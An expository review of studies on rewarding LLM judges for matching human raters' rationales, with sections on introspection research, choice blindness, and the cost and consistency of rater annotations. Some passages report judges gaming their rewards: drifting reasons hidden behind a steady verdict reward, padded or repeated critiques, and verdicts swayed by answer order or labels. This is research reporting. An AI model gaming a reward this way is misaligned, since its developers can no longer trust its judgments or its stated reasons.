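Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons less like the raters'. A second judge, also rewarded for its reasons, earned nearly the same reward for its verdicts throughout training, so developers who monitored only that reward would not have noticed the difference in reasons. Before training, 18% of the reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other. This rose to 62% after training on verdicts alone and fell to 0.05% with the added reward for reasons. The researchers think the judge drops careful checking for easier cues because checking takes more work and does little to raise the verdict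 reward.

On 207 creative-writing cases, the reward for reasons raised consistency by only 0.014 over the untrained model. It mainly prevented the drop in consistency that training on verdicts caused. The gain on HelpSteer3 was much larger, but this may be partly because the judge learned which kinds of fault HelpSteer3's raters tend to write down. A judge could learn that without getting better at finding the faults that matter in a story.

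The judges' verdicts improved on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which contain no human rationales. RM-Bench uses pairs of responses with subtle errors and misleading differences in style, and JudgeBench uses difficult questions of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
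| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The gains varied by subject. On JudgeBench, the larger model's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 95.2% in programming and stayed at 82.1% in mathematics. The researchers also used each version of this judge to train another language model. On the creative writing portion of the benchmark Arena Hard v2, the model trained with the judge rewarded for its reasons scored 69.1%, compared with 62.0% for the model trained with the verdict-only judge. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error.

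Binghai Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the judge only for its reasons. This failed because the judge's verdicts stopped matching the reasons it had just written. A model can therefore learn to list people's reasons without learning to base its decisions on them.

### Critiques as a second source of reward

Zongqi Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the judge having only two answers to choose between, so that it can often be right by guessing. In mathematics, a wrong argument seldom leads to the right answer because there are so many possible answers. In one of their examples, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. The judge correctly prefers the first but says that both are factually correct and that the first is better structured. The human critique says that the second contains historical errors.

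On the validation set of HelpSteer3, a right verdict came with a flawed critique 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% for a specialized judge model with 7 billion parameters. In mathematics, such mismatches were rare for every model. A critique counted as flawed if it had too little in common with the human one, so these figures may include critiques that gave a different but equally good reason.

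The researchers checked this shortcut on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand as correct or incorrect. GPT-5-mini, the model that later calculated the reward, agreed with 42 of their labels when it compared each critique with the human one, but with only 24 when it had no human critique to compare. At least in this small sample, people's critiques gave the model information that it could not supply itself.

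The reward uses an F1 score, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the judge's main points that match the human critique, and recall is the share of the human critique's main points that the judge found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the human critique makes two main points. A judge that makes three points, including both of these, has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.8. A judge that makes six points, including both, has the same recall but a precision of 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. If both judges reach the right verdict, each gets a reward of 1, but only the first gets the fixed bonus for an F1 above 0.5. A judge that reaches the wrong verdict gets 0, regardless of its critique. This is more lenient than Binghai Wang and colleagues' reward, which is 0 for a right verdict without matching reasons.

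Precision matters because judges exploited simpler rewards. When Zongqi Wang and colleagues rewarded recall alone, the judge wrote more and more criticisms to match the human ones, and its benchmark accuracy fell. When they rewarded F1 instead, the judge eventually learned to repeat the same criticism many times, and they had to instruct GPT-5-mini to score repetitive critiques zero. Average precision also has a gap, because unmatched reasons at the end of a list don't lower it.

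### Predicting the reward where no critique exists

Most preference datasets contain no human critiques. Of the 164,062 comparisons in Zongqi Wang and colleagues' training set, only the 36,255 from HelpSteer3 had them. To make use of the critiques they had, the researchers first tried a test on HelpSteer3 alone, using critiques for half of the items and rewarding only verdicts on the other half. This did worse than rewarding only verdicts throughout. They attribute the result to conflicting rewards, since equally good judgments could be rewarded differently depending on which half an item was in.

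They solved this with a second model, MetaRM, which predicts the reward that a critique would have earned:

1. On items with human critiques, GPT-5-mini compares the judge's critique with the human one and calculates the reward.
2. MetaRM reads the prompt, both answers and the judge's critique, but not the human critique. It trains to predict the reward from step 1.
3. On items without human critiques, a right verdict earns 1 plus the bonus that MetaRM predicts.
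4. The judge trains on both kinds of item, and the cycle starts again.

MetaRM has to keep learning because the judge's critiques change during training. A version frozen at the start became steadily less accurate. With the updated version, the judge performed about as well as it did with human critiques for every item, although the researchers warn that this may not hold for data unlike HelpSteer3.

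In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the full set averaged 63.4% accuracy over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for the same judge trained without the reward for critiques. (The published table lists the first average as 64.8%, but the seven scores average 63.4%.) The gain is modest, but accuracy improved on all seven benchmarks, most of which are unrelated to HelpSteer3.

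The critiques also became more useful for revising answers. Zongqi Wang and colleagues gave them to Gemini 2.5 Pro and told it to make only the edits each critique required. On the programming benchmark HumanEval+, 87.2% of the edited programs were correct, compared with 82.3% when the critiques came from the verdict-only judge. On mathematics problems, the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%. These results do not depend on similarity to human text, so the judge had learned more than to imitate raters' wording.

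What MetaRM learned is less clear. It isn't given the human critique for the item it is scoring, so it has to rely on how good the judge's critique looks beside the two answers. It may check the critique against the answers, or it may favour critiques that sound specific and severe. After training, the judge used words such as "unusable" and "incorrect" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often, which fits either explanation.

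### Does the written reason drive the verdict?

Both studies measure whether a judge states the reasons people give, but to share a reason, the judge must also base its decision on it. A caterer may know that a guest avoids pork for religious reasons and plan the menu accordingly without holding that religion. Binghai Wang and colleagues put the judge in a similar position by prompting it to choose the answer that "will be more favored by human expert annotators", so the reasons it gives could be predictions of what the experts would write.

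High agreement with people's reasons doesn't require training on them. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, October 2026) describes DeCert, a method that uses human verdicts but no human rationales. It grades a judge's reasoning on whether the claims are true of the answers, whether they cover the important differences, and whether they are enough to support the verdict. For the last test, it assumes that the answer the judge rejected wins on every criterion the judge left out. In general conversation, correctness counts for 30% of the decision, following instructions for 30%, completeness for 25% and clarity for 15%. If a judge prefers the first answer but shows only that it is more correct, the second could still win on everything else, and the balance is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. If the judge also shows that the first answer follows the instructions better, the balance is 0.60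 − 0.40 = +0.20, and the verdict follows however the answers compare on completeness and clarity.

Sun and colleagues trained judges to prefer well-supported reasoning to poorly supported reasoning, even when both led to the right verdict. The average precision of a judge's reasons, measured against the raters' checklists, rose from 0.206 to 0.262. This measure differs from rationale consistency, so these figures are not comparable with the ones above. Raters and judges may mention the same fault simply because it is there. A match is therefore some evidence that a judge has found a normative reason, but weak evidence that it learned the reason from people.

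Verdicts can also depend on factors missing from the written reasons. When Sun and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and no DeCert training changed its preferred answer 39% of the time. It chose the right answer for 64% of pairs in the original order, but for only 45% was it right in both orders. The content of the answers stayed the same, so nothing the model wrote about that content could justify the change. DeCert training reduced the rate of changed preferences to 26%.

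Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, directly tested the influence of irrelevant labels. They had a language model write two paraphrases of a summary and told the judge that a language model had written one and an older kind of program had written the other. They then swapped the labels. The verdict should have stayed the same because the summaries did. The table shows how often it changed for five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

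| How the judge worked | Verdicts changed after the labels were swapped |
|---|---|
| Gave a verdict with a short explanation | 76–85% |
| Considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first | 76–82% |
| Wrote notes with quotations, then scored the summaries from those notes alone | 5–22% |

Having judges think through a list of criteria before deciding made almost no difference. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, judges that used the criteria were even more likely than the others to write explanations that favoured it, for example by treating length as detail. Reasons given before a verdict can therefore be swayed by the same irrelevant cue as the verdict. Fixing the evidence in advance worked much better, probably partly because these judges usually, and correctly, called the paraphrases a tie when they saw no labels. Tapwal and colleagues tested only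 small models on summaries, so the figures may not apply to stronger judges, and they give no margins of error.

Sun and colleagues ran a similar test to the stated-reason test, but they edited the answers instead of the judge's reasons. They made a small change to one answer that added or removed an important fault, then checked whether the judge's reasons changed to match. DeCert training raised the share of reasons that changed accordingly from 64.5% to 88.9% for Llama, and lowered the share that repeated a claim that was no longer true from 34.0% to 11.1%. This shows that the written reasons depend on the answers, but not that the verdict depends on the written reasons, and the researchers say that their results do not establish how the judge decides.

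The strongest evidence for a link between a judge's reasons and its verdicts is indirect. Binghai Wang and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in their reward, and the one with better reasons gave better verdicts on pairs it had never seen. If the reasons had no connection with the verdict, improving them should not have helped. The judge may use a reason it has just written, such as "the first answer exceeds 100 characters", to decide, or training on reasons may have improved its verdicts even when it writes none. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by inserting a false reason into the judge's list, but neither Alibaba study reports one.

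### Why matching worked where imitation had failed

In the HelpSteer2-Preference experiment, learning to write raters' rationales worked less well than learning the choice alone. The 2026 results do not contradict this, because the judges were trained differently. The earlier judge had to reproduce a rater's wording, so the verdict counted for little in its training. The newer judges can write in their own words without penalty, but they get no reward if their verdict is wrong.

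Judges trained with reinforcement learning also learn from their own bad judgments. The training makes poor reasons less likely as well as good ones more likely, while a judge that imitates raters sees only text it should produce. Sun and colleagues partly tested this difference. They first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the best judgments from a pool that language models had written, which raised its accuracy in both orders only from 53.6% to 53.8%. Training it to prefer better judgments to worse ones then raised this to 62.9%. Imitation alone raised Llama's accuracy by 9 points, however.

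One of the 2026 studies also used cleaner text. Binghai Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 remove praise and vague remarks from the HelpSteer3 comments before training their judges, whereas the HelpSteer2-Preference judge was trained on praise and vague remarks as well as specific faults. Zongqi Wang and colleagues kept the original critiques and had GPT-5-mini compare only their main points, which could include praise. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so it's unclear which mattered most.

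The two sets of experiments also make different comparisons. In 2024, the alternative was a judge that wrote no reasons. In 2026, both judges wrote reasons, but only one was rewarded for the content of its reasons. The newer studies therefore show that checking a judge's reasons against people's helps, but not that a judge needs to write reasons. In Zongqi Wang and colleagues' comparison, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that only outputs a score averaged 68.7% on the seven benchmarks, 5 points more than their judge of similar size. Their 32-billion-parameter judge reached 73.0%, slightly above the 71.8% of a 70-billion-parameter score-only model, though these models were trained on different data.

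## Are the reasons that raters write the reasons for which they chose?

Some methods reward a judge model for matching raters' rationales, or push a reward model towards the feature a rater named. If the aim is to learn why raters chose as they did, those rationales have to be accurate. Psychologists have doubted such reports since the 1970s. In their experiments, people overlooked influences on their choices and gave confident reasons for choices they had not made. Researchers have recently begun running similar tests on people who rate AI outputs.

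### Causes that people do not report

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which researchers knew what had influenced people and could compare it with what people reported. In the best-known case, summarized in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), a study of AI raters, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position, and people instead described differences between the pairs.

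Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people who explain a choice often name a cause that fits their general theory of such choices, instead of looking back at the process that produced the choice. The theory may be right, so a report can be accurate without any introspection. Nisbett and Wilson expect reports to be accurate when the true influence is noticeable and seems a plausible cause, and inaccurate otherwise.

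By that account, a rater who rejects an answer for a glaring error will probably report the error, while a rater swayed by a confident tone may not mention it. Raters can also take the theory from their guidelines. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines put correctness near the top, so a rater who chose by length could have given correctness as a more respectable reason.

Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that a reanalysis of one of Nisbett's studies showed that people had access to these processes. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* recounts the long dispute with Ericsson and Simon, who argued in 1984 that verbal reports are a rich source of data when researchers combine them with other evidence. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims went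 too far.

The stocking experiment is still disputed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. One way to develop this objection is to separate what caused a choice from what the chooser had in mind. If a shopper said her pair felt softer, she may have had softness in mind, even if the position of the stockings made her think of it. She would then have reported her motivating reason correctly, but her report would still mislead a reward model, because the stockings did not differ in softness.

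### Choice blindness

The stocking experiment shows a gap between causes and reported reasons only across a group, since any one shopper might have picked the rightmost pair for a reason other than its position. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested for this gap in individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the participant had rejected, then asked why the participant had chosen it.

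Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting every later sign of suspicion raises the figure to at most 26%. Participants given unlimited time and dissimilar faces still noticed no more than 27% of swaps when they happened. Of those who missed every swap, 84% believed that they would have noticed one.

Some of the reasons could not have been why participants made their choice. A participant who had chosen a blonde woman might cite the dark hair of the woman in the swapped photograph. Other participants described the face they had picked, such as by mentioning a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Independent coders compared reasons for swapped and unswapped photographs and found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty.

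Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people invent reasons for their real choices too, but the experiment doesn't establish this. People may report real reasons when they have them and invent equally fluent ones when they don't. The experiment does show that detail and confidence are poor evidence that a stated reason led to the choice. This matters for projects that select rationales by how specific they are. A specific rationale is more useful for finding a fault in an answer, but the rater may have noticed that fault only after choosing.

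Later studies found the effect with more than faces. Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom also used abstract patterns, and found that participants often remembered the swapped choice as their own. Wu cites studies of moral and political attitudes in which people noticed a third to a half of the reversals at the time, and defended the reversed positions on contested issues.

### Swapped answers in an AI rating task

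Wu adapted the experiment to AI outputs. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. After some choices, Wu showed participants a new page with one answer labeled as their choice and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps. For the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star, one participant chose an answer about the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant saw the rejected answer, which describes Lucifer itself as a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate". Language models sorted all 200 justifications by which answer they described, and the classifications were also checked manually.

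| Content of the justification | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Reports that this is not the chosen answer | 9.0% |
| Fits the answer the participant had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Fits the rejected answer now on the screen | 21.0% |
| Too vague to fit either in particular, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

The figure of 91% undetected swaps therefore exaggerates how often people invented reasons. Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly defended the rejected answer. More than a third described the original choice even though a different answer was on the screen, which suggests that these participants wrote from memory and may have reported what they noticed when they chose. The vague justifications would be little use for training even if sincere.

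The conditions in this experiment also made mistakes more likely. The justification page showed only one answer, while professional rating platforms often keep both visible. The answers were short, and participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, so many pairs were probably close. A specialist who has spent half an hour comparing two programs may be harder to fool.

Wu takes the result as a warning about preference labels. In a separate experiment, flipping a sixth to a third of the labels halved the average score gap that a reward model learned, with little loss of accuracy. But participants in the swap experiment had chosen before the swap, so the swaps cast doubt on people's rationales, not on their recorded choices.

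In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether raters' choices reflect preferences they already had. They draw on research in which people form preferences on the spot from whatever considerations stand out, and give different answers when the wording or order changes. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from public datasets, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that many raters have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. On unfamiliar or value-laden questions, though, a rater may have no earlier reason to report, and may form the preference partly by writing the rationale.

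Using language models as raters does not avoid the problem. Wu also told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Most corrected the false claim almost every time when their written reasons were still in the conversation, but some became much easier to mislead when their first message contained only the choice. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time without its reasons, compared with 1.5% with them.

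### When giving reasons changes the judgment

Asking people for a reason can also change the judgment that the reason is meant to explain. In Wilson and Schooler (1991), *Thinking too much*, 49 students rated brands of strawberry jam. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did about each jam agreed less with experts' ratings than students who did not. In a second experiment, 243 students chose among college courses, and analysing reasons again moved choices away from expert opinion. According to JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, the researchers suggest that introspection made people focus on salient but irrelevant features.

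Expert opinion is a questionable standard for taste, since a student who disagrees with the experts about jam is not necessarily mistaken. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that thinking about reasons might even produce better-informed attitudes. They instead judged choices by people's own later satisfaction. Participants chose a poster to take home, and those who had first thought about their reasons were less satisfied with it weeks later.

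Suppose a rater prefers the rhythm of one answer but finds it easier to describe the other's headings. If she knows she must write a rationale, she may choose the answer that is easier to defend. Choices collected with rationales might then differ from those collected without them, and the difference would affect even a reward model trained only on the choices. Researchers could measure this by asking a random half of the raters for reasons and comparing the two halves' choices.

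The effect need not be harmful. A rater who has to justify her choice between two medical answers may check the dose and change her mind for the better. Most people can tell whether they like a jam by tasting it, but reading a confident medical answer does not show them whether the dose is correct. The jam experiments are therefore a better guide to judgments of style than to judgments of fact.

### Features inferred from the choices

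Researchers can also estimate from choices alone which features raters favour, then compare those features with the reasons raters write. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* (2025) made such estimates for six datasets. Five to ten features, such as the use of several paragraphs with headings, accounted for much of the preference signal that a less transparent model could predict from the text.

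Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, extended the work to seven datasets and added a check against written explanations. Their method has four steps:

1. An embedding model converts each answer into a vector, and the program subtracts one answer's vector from the other's.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes complicated data with a few features at a time, expresses each difference using about four of 32 features.
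3. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. A second one tests the description on new pairs.
4. A regression estimates how much each feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of winning when the difference in length is held constant.

The features achieved about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over chance. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's win rate by 48%. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between models, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31%, often because users preferred a toxic answer to a correct refusal. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025), an earlier method, uses a language model to propose principles that explain the choices. In Movva and colleagues' comparison, its principles did not capture LMArena users' preference for unsafe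 answers.

For the check, Movva and colleagues used 5,000 explanations from Community Alignment, whose raters were told to rely only on their own opinion. Their explanations are therefore better suited to this check than rationales written to a rubric. A language model judged whether each explanation mentioned any of the four features on which the two answers differed most. It found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% when it checked for four unrelated features.

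This is evidence that raters describe real differences between answers, but a match doesn't show that the difference caused the rater's choice. It is also possible for a reason to be real without matching. For example, one rater chose an outline for a 20-minute film because it was "the most structured". The strongest feature the program identified was that the answer centred on time and time management, and the outline did give a running time for each part. The rater and the program seem to have described the same quality in different words.

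Some mismatches between the reasons raters write and the reasons inferred from their choices are unavoidable. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. But most of the HelpSteer2-Preference rationales that Wang and colleagues classified mentioned correctness. A method that cannot detect correctness would attribute those choices to whatever usually accompanies correctness, such as detail or a confident tone.

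An inferred feature can also be the wrong explanation. Answers in Community Alignment that emphasized environmental sustainability had a win rate 34% lower, and when Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. The raters were probably not hostile to environmentalism, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A rationale such as "I didn't ask about that" would have given the better explanation. Without it, a reward model might penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it. Movva and colleagues warn that their features are correlations and may not have caused anyone's choice.

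### Causal reasons and endorsed reasons

Suppose a rater picks an answer for its headings but writes that she picked it because it is more accurate. A reward model trained with ReCouPLe or with Peng and colleagues' method would learn from her choice to reward accuracy and discount headings. It would then mispredict her next choice between a plain, accurate answer and a well-formatted, inaccurate one.

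That may be the better outcome. Nobody wants a model to learn to prefer stockings because they are on the right. If the rater learned how much the headings had influenced her, she might well wish she had checked the facts. Accuracy would then be the reason she endorses, although it did not cause her choice. A developer who wants a model to meet people's standards rather than repeat their lapses has grounds to train on the reason she wrote.

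This defence has two difficulties. People often respond to qualities they cannot name, and the jam experiments suggest that they can judge better when they don't analyse their reasons. A rater may prefer a condolence letter for its tone but write only that it is "clear". Training that discounts everything except clarity would then ignore the tone that made the letter good.

The other is that a few sentences written straight after a choice are weak evidence of what someone endorses. Participants in the choice blindness experiments gave reasons for the opposite of what they had chosen moments earlier, so a rater may write down a standard and no longer hold it by the next question. If Nisbett and Wilson are right about where such reasons come from, many rationales also express common theories about what makes an answer good. Those theories already appear many times in a language model's training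 data, so the model could probably produce the same rationales without the rater.

The defence is therefore strongest where raters work to an agreed standard and someone can check whether an answer meets it. It is weakest for tone, humour and style, where the rater's reaction may be the best evidence available.

### Changing the cited feature and asking again

An experiment could determine which kind of reason a rationale gives. Suppose raters compare answer A, which is accurate and has headings, with answer B, which contains an error and has no headings. They choose A and write that it is more accurate. Later, the researchers show one group of these raters the same pair again, a second group the pair with the error in B corrected, and a third group the pair with the headings removed from A. The table gives invented results for two possible causes of the original choice.

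| What moved the raters | Choose A again, same pair | Choose A, error in B corrected | Choose A, headings removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 50% | 80% |
| Headings | 85% | 80% | 50% |

The researchers need a group that sees the same pair because people don't always repeat their choices. Without it, they might conclude that whatever they had changed caused the 15% to switch. They would also need raters who had not written a rationale the first time, because writing "more accurate" might make a rater care more about accuracy in later rounds. Wu cites evidence for a similar effect, in which people who believe they chose a face go on to prefer it.

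To test endorsement, the researchers would show raters from the second row a plain, accurate answer beside a well-formatted one with an error, point out the error, and ask which answer a model should learn to write. Raters may say what sounds responsible, so it would help to check later which answer they actually used, as the poster study later measured satisfaction.

If the raters chose the response because of its accuracy, developers can train on both the comparison and the rationale. If they chose it because of its headings but still think accuracy should decide, the rationale is the better guide wherever it conflicts with the choice. If they still prefer it for its headings after they learn of the error, the rationale describes neither why they chose it nor how they think responses should be judged, and developers who want to learn from these raters can use only the choice.

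## What do written reasons cost in effort, money and consistency?

A rater who has read two answers closely enough to choose between them has already done part of the work of explaining the choice. Zaidan and colleagues therefore expected that highlighting the phrases that supported a verdict would take little extra effort. They tested this by timing two of the researchers and two paid students, who each judged 50 film reviews without highlighting and another 50 with it. The times below are per kilobyte of text, about 170 words.

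| Rater | Phrases highlighted per review | Verdict only | Verdict and highlights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 5.0 | 15 seconds | 24 seconds | 1.6 |
| Second student | 10.1 | 7 seconds | 30 seconds | 4.5 |
| First researcher | 6.5 | 9 seconds | 17 seconds | 1.9 |
| Second researcher | 11.4 | 25 seconds | 61 seconds | 2.4 |

Highlighting roughly doubled the time for three of the four raters. The second student's ratio was much higher, mainly because that student gave verdicts without highlighting so quickly. Highlighting added more time for the second researcher than for the second student. The raters also highlighted a third set of reviews whose verdicts they already knew. Judging and highlighting together took 4% to 38% less time than doing the two tasks separately, so the tasks shared some work, but the amount varied a lot between raters.

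Nine years later, *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) found that supporting a judgment with an excerpt took almost no extra time. Paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, judged how relevant a web page was to a search query. In one version of the task, they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support their judgment. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks averaged 27 seconds without the excerpt and 29 seconds with it. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) reports the same two figures, but it reanalyses the same experiment and so doesn't independently confirm them.

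Several differences could explain why giving reasons doubled the time in Zaidan's study but changed it by only two seconds on Mechanical Turk. Zaidan's raters marked five to eleven phrases in each review, while the Mechanical Turk workers copied one passage, which is quick once a worker has found the sentence that makes a page relevant. Practice also mattered, because the version with excerpts took longer at first and the times converged only as workers gained experience. Only 8% of workers reached 20 tasks, although they supplied about half of the judgments. Both versions paid five cents, so workers who found excerpts slow had a reason to leave early. Kutlu and colleagues confirmed that the workers who stayed sped up, but we don't know how fast the others would have become.

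Thorough marking takes far longer. *ERASER* (2019), which presents a collection of tests for models that give evidence for their answers, reports that people took an average of 5 minutes to highlight all the relevant evidence in a film review, 21 minutes in a general text of 800 to 1,500 tokens, and 31 minutes in a medical document. Zaidan's raters took between half a minute and two minutes to give only a verdict on a film review.

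None of these projects timed people writing reasons in their own words. The rationales in HelpSteer2-Preference average about 100 words. At 40 words a minute, typing one takes two and a half minutes, not counting time spent deciding what to say. The longest critiques allowed in HelpSteer3 would take more than six minutes to type.

Copying an excerpt takes less effort than writing a reason, but a rater can't copy something that isn't there. When a page was irrelevant, workers in the Mechanical Turk experiment often had nothing useful to quote. Some entered "N/A", one copied the Latin filler text from an unfinished website, and others asked for a comment box. Raters of language model outputs would often have the same problem, because many critiques concern what an answer leaves out, as in Scheurer and colleagues' study.

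### Prices

The best-known figure for the cost of written feedback is the $40,000 that Scheurer and colleagues spent on 5,000 posts, or $8 per post. That amount covered comparisons, ideal summaries and final evaluations as well as critiques, and it can't be broken down further, so $8 is only an upper limit on the price of a critique.

*ER-Test* (2022), which studied how human rationales affect the training of text classifiers, paid raters $0.25 for a label, $0.30 for a rationale and $0.35 for both. Adding a rationale to a label therefore raised the pay by 40%. The researchers set these rates from rough estimates made in advance, so the 40% is only a guess at the extra time a rationale takes.

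| Source | Job | Price |
|---|---|---|
| McDonnell and colleagues | Judge a web page, with or without an excerpt | $0.05 |
| *ER-Test* | Label an example and give a rationale | $0.35 |
| *ERASER* | Highlight all the evidence in a film review | About $0.70 (5 minutes at $8.50 an hour) |
| *ERASER* | The same for a longer general text | $1.50 |
| *ERASER* | The same for a medical document, by a medical professional | $13 |
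| Scheurer and colleagues | Comparison, critique and ideal summary of a post | At most $8, evaluation included |

Researchers can easily misjudge how long this work takes. The $1.50 job took 21 minutes, longer than the researchers had expected, so raters earned about $4.30 an hour. The five cents that McDonnell and colleagues paid came to roughly $6 an hour for experienced workers and less for those still learning the task.

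The cost of written rationales can be roughly estimated from their length. HelpSteer2-Preference contains 24,698 rationales, or about 2.5 million words. Typing them at 40 words a minute would take about 1,000 hours and, at *ER-Test*'s minimum rate of $16 an hour, cost about $16,500 for the typing alone. Part of this expense comes from asking three to five people about every pair, which a project does to make its choices reliable, whether or not it collects reasons.

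### Do raters who give reasons take more care?

A rater can choose an answer at random in a second, but inventing a believable reason for it may take as long as doing the job honestly. McDonnell and colleagues expected that asking for reasons would encourage reflection and discourage cheating. They collected five judgments for each of 700 web pages and compared them with official relevance judgments. For this test they ignored the excerpts that raters gave as reasons, so any gain in accuracy had to come from asking for them.

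| Judgments per page | Accuracy without excerpts | Accuracy with excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| One | 65% | 80% |
| Five, combined | 86% | 92% |

The 15-point gain for single judgments is large, and it isn't explained by more experienced workers doing the version that required excerpts. Kutlu and colleagues split the workers by experience, using the 43% of the data that hadn't been lost, and found that both groups were more accurate when they had to supply an excerpt.

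The better judgments may reflect who chose the task rather than greater care. Workers on Mechanical Turk pick their own tasks, and careless ones may have skipped the version that required more work for the same five cents. A developer who recruits from an open marketplace would benefit either way, but one with a fixed team of raters would benefit only if asking for rationales changed how each person worked. Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that they could test their explanation only through the answers people submitted, and suggest interviewing workers or asking them to think aloud.

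Evidence from other tasks is weaker or points the other way. Kutlu and colleagues describe a 2017 image-labelling study in which asking for written justifications did not, by itself, make workers more accurate. They suspect that free text makes workers less accountable than an excerpt does, because a program can check whether an excerpt comes from the page. An earlier project that required written comments received a lot of unhelpful text. In *ER-Test*, raters agreed on labels slightly less when they also gave rationales (0.70 against 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, that project had already removed people who submitted empty or careless responses, and they may be the people whose work would have improved if they were asked for reasons. For matters of taste, the jam and poster experiments suggest that analysing one's reasons can make a choice worse.

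There is better evidence that reasons help someone else catch mistakes. In a third version of the Mechanical Turk task, a second worker saw the first worker's verdict and excerpt, then confirmed or changed the verdict. For a query about dogs for adoption, one worker marked a page as probably not relevant and quoted a line about a sanctuary offering "pigs, piggy, piggies". The reviewer agreed, noting that the site mentioned dogs but seemed to focus on pigs. One judge and one reviewer together reached 85% accuracy, about the same as five workers who gave no excerpts. At the speeds of experienced workers, the pair would take 55 seconds in total and the five workers 135.

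### Agreement on choices

Researchers usually measure consistency between raters with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each pick the first answer half the time, they will agree on 50% of pairs by chance. If they agree on 75%, kappa is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. Scheurer's raters agreed with each other on 70% of a selection of comparisons, which gives a kappa of 0.4 under the same assumption.

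Wang and colleagues used a weighted version of kappa for HelpSteer2-Preference, where raters graded each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. This version penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between −3 and 3 counts nine times as much as one between −1 and 1. Kappa for the raw grades was 0.489, which means the raters' squared disagreement was about half of what chance would produce.

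The researchers then cleaned the data in two steps. For each pair of responses, they kept the three closest grades and dropped the pair if those spanned more than two points. This removed 10% of pairs and raised kappa to 0.843. Next they dropped pairs whose average grade rounded to zero, such as one with grades of −1, −1 and 1. This removed 22% of the remaining pairs and raised kappa to 0.878. Wang and colleagues take the final kappa as a sign that the data are reliable.

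The filters would produce a high kappa from almost any data, because the first one selects for agreement, which is what kappa measures. The table compares the filters' effect in HelpSteer2-Preference with the effect they would have on grades from three hypothetical raters who ignore the responses and pick one of the six grades at random.

| Stage | Real raters: kappa | Real raters: pairs left | Random raters: kappa | Random raters: pairs left |
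|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | 0.489 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Widely spread grades removed | 0.843 | 90% | 0.83 | 28% |
| Near-ties removed | 0.878 | About 70% | 0.86 | 25% |

After filtering, the random raters look nearly as consistent as the real ones. The raw kappa and the share of pairs that survived filtering are much better measures of how far people agreed. However, the real project's share was helped by having up to five raters, which made it easier to find three similar grades.

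The filters also determine whose reasons reach the model. If four raters grade a pair −2, 1, 2 and 3, the procedure keeps the last three grades and records a preference of 2 for the second response. The first rater may have misread the prompt, or may have been the only one to look up a date and find it wrong. Only the rationale could show which, so a project that discards dissenting grades before anyone reads the rationales can't distinguish the two cases.

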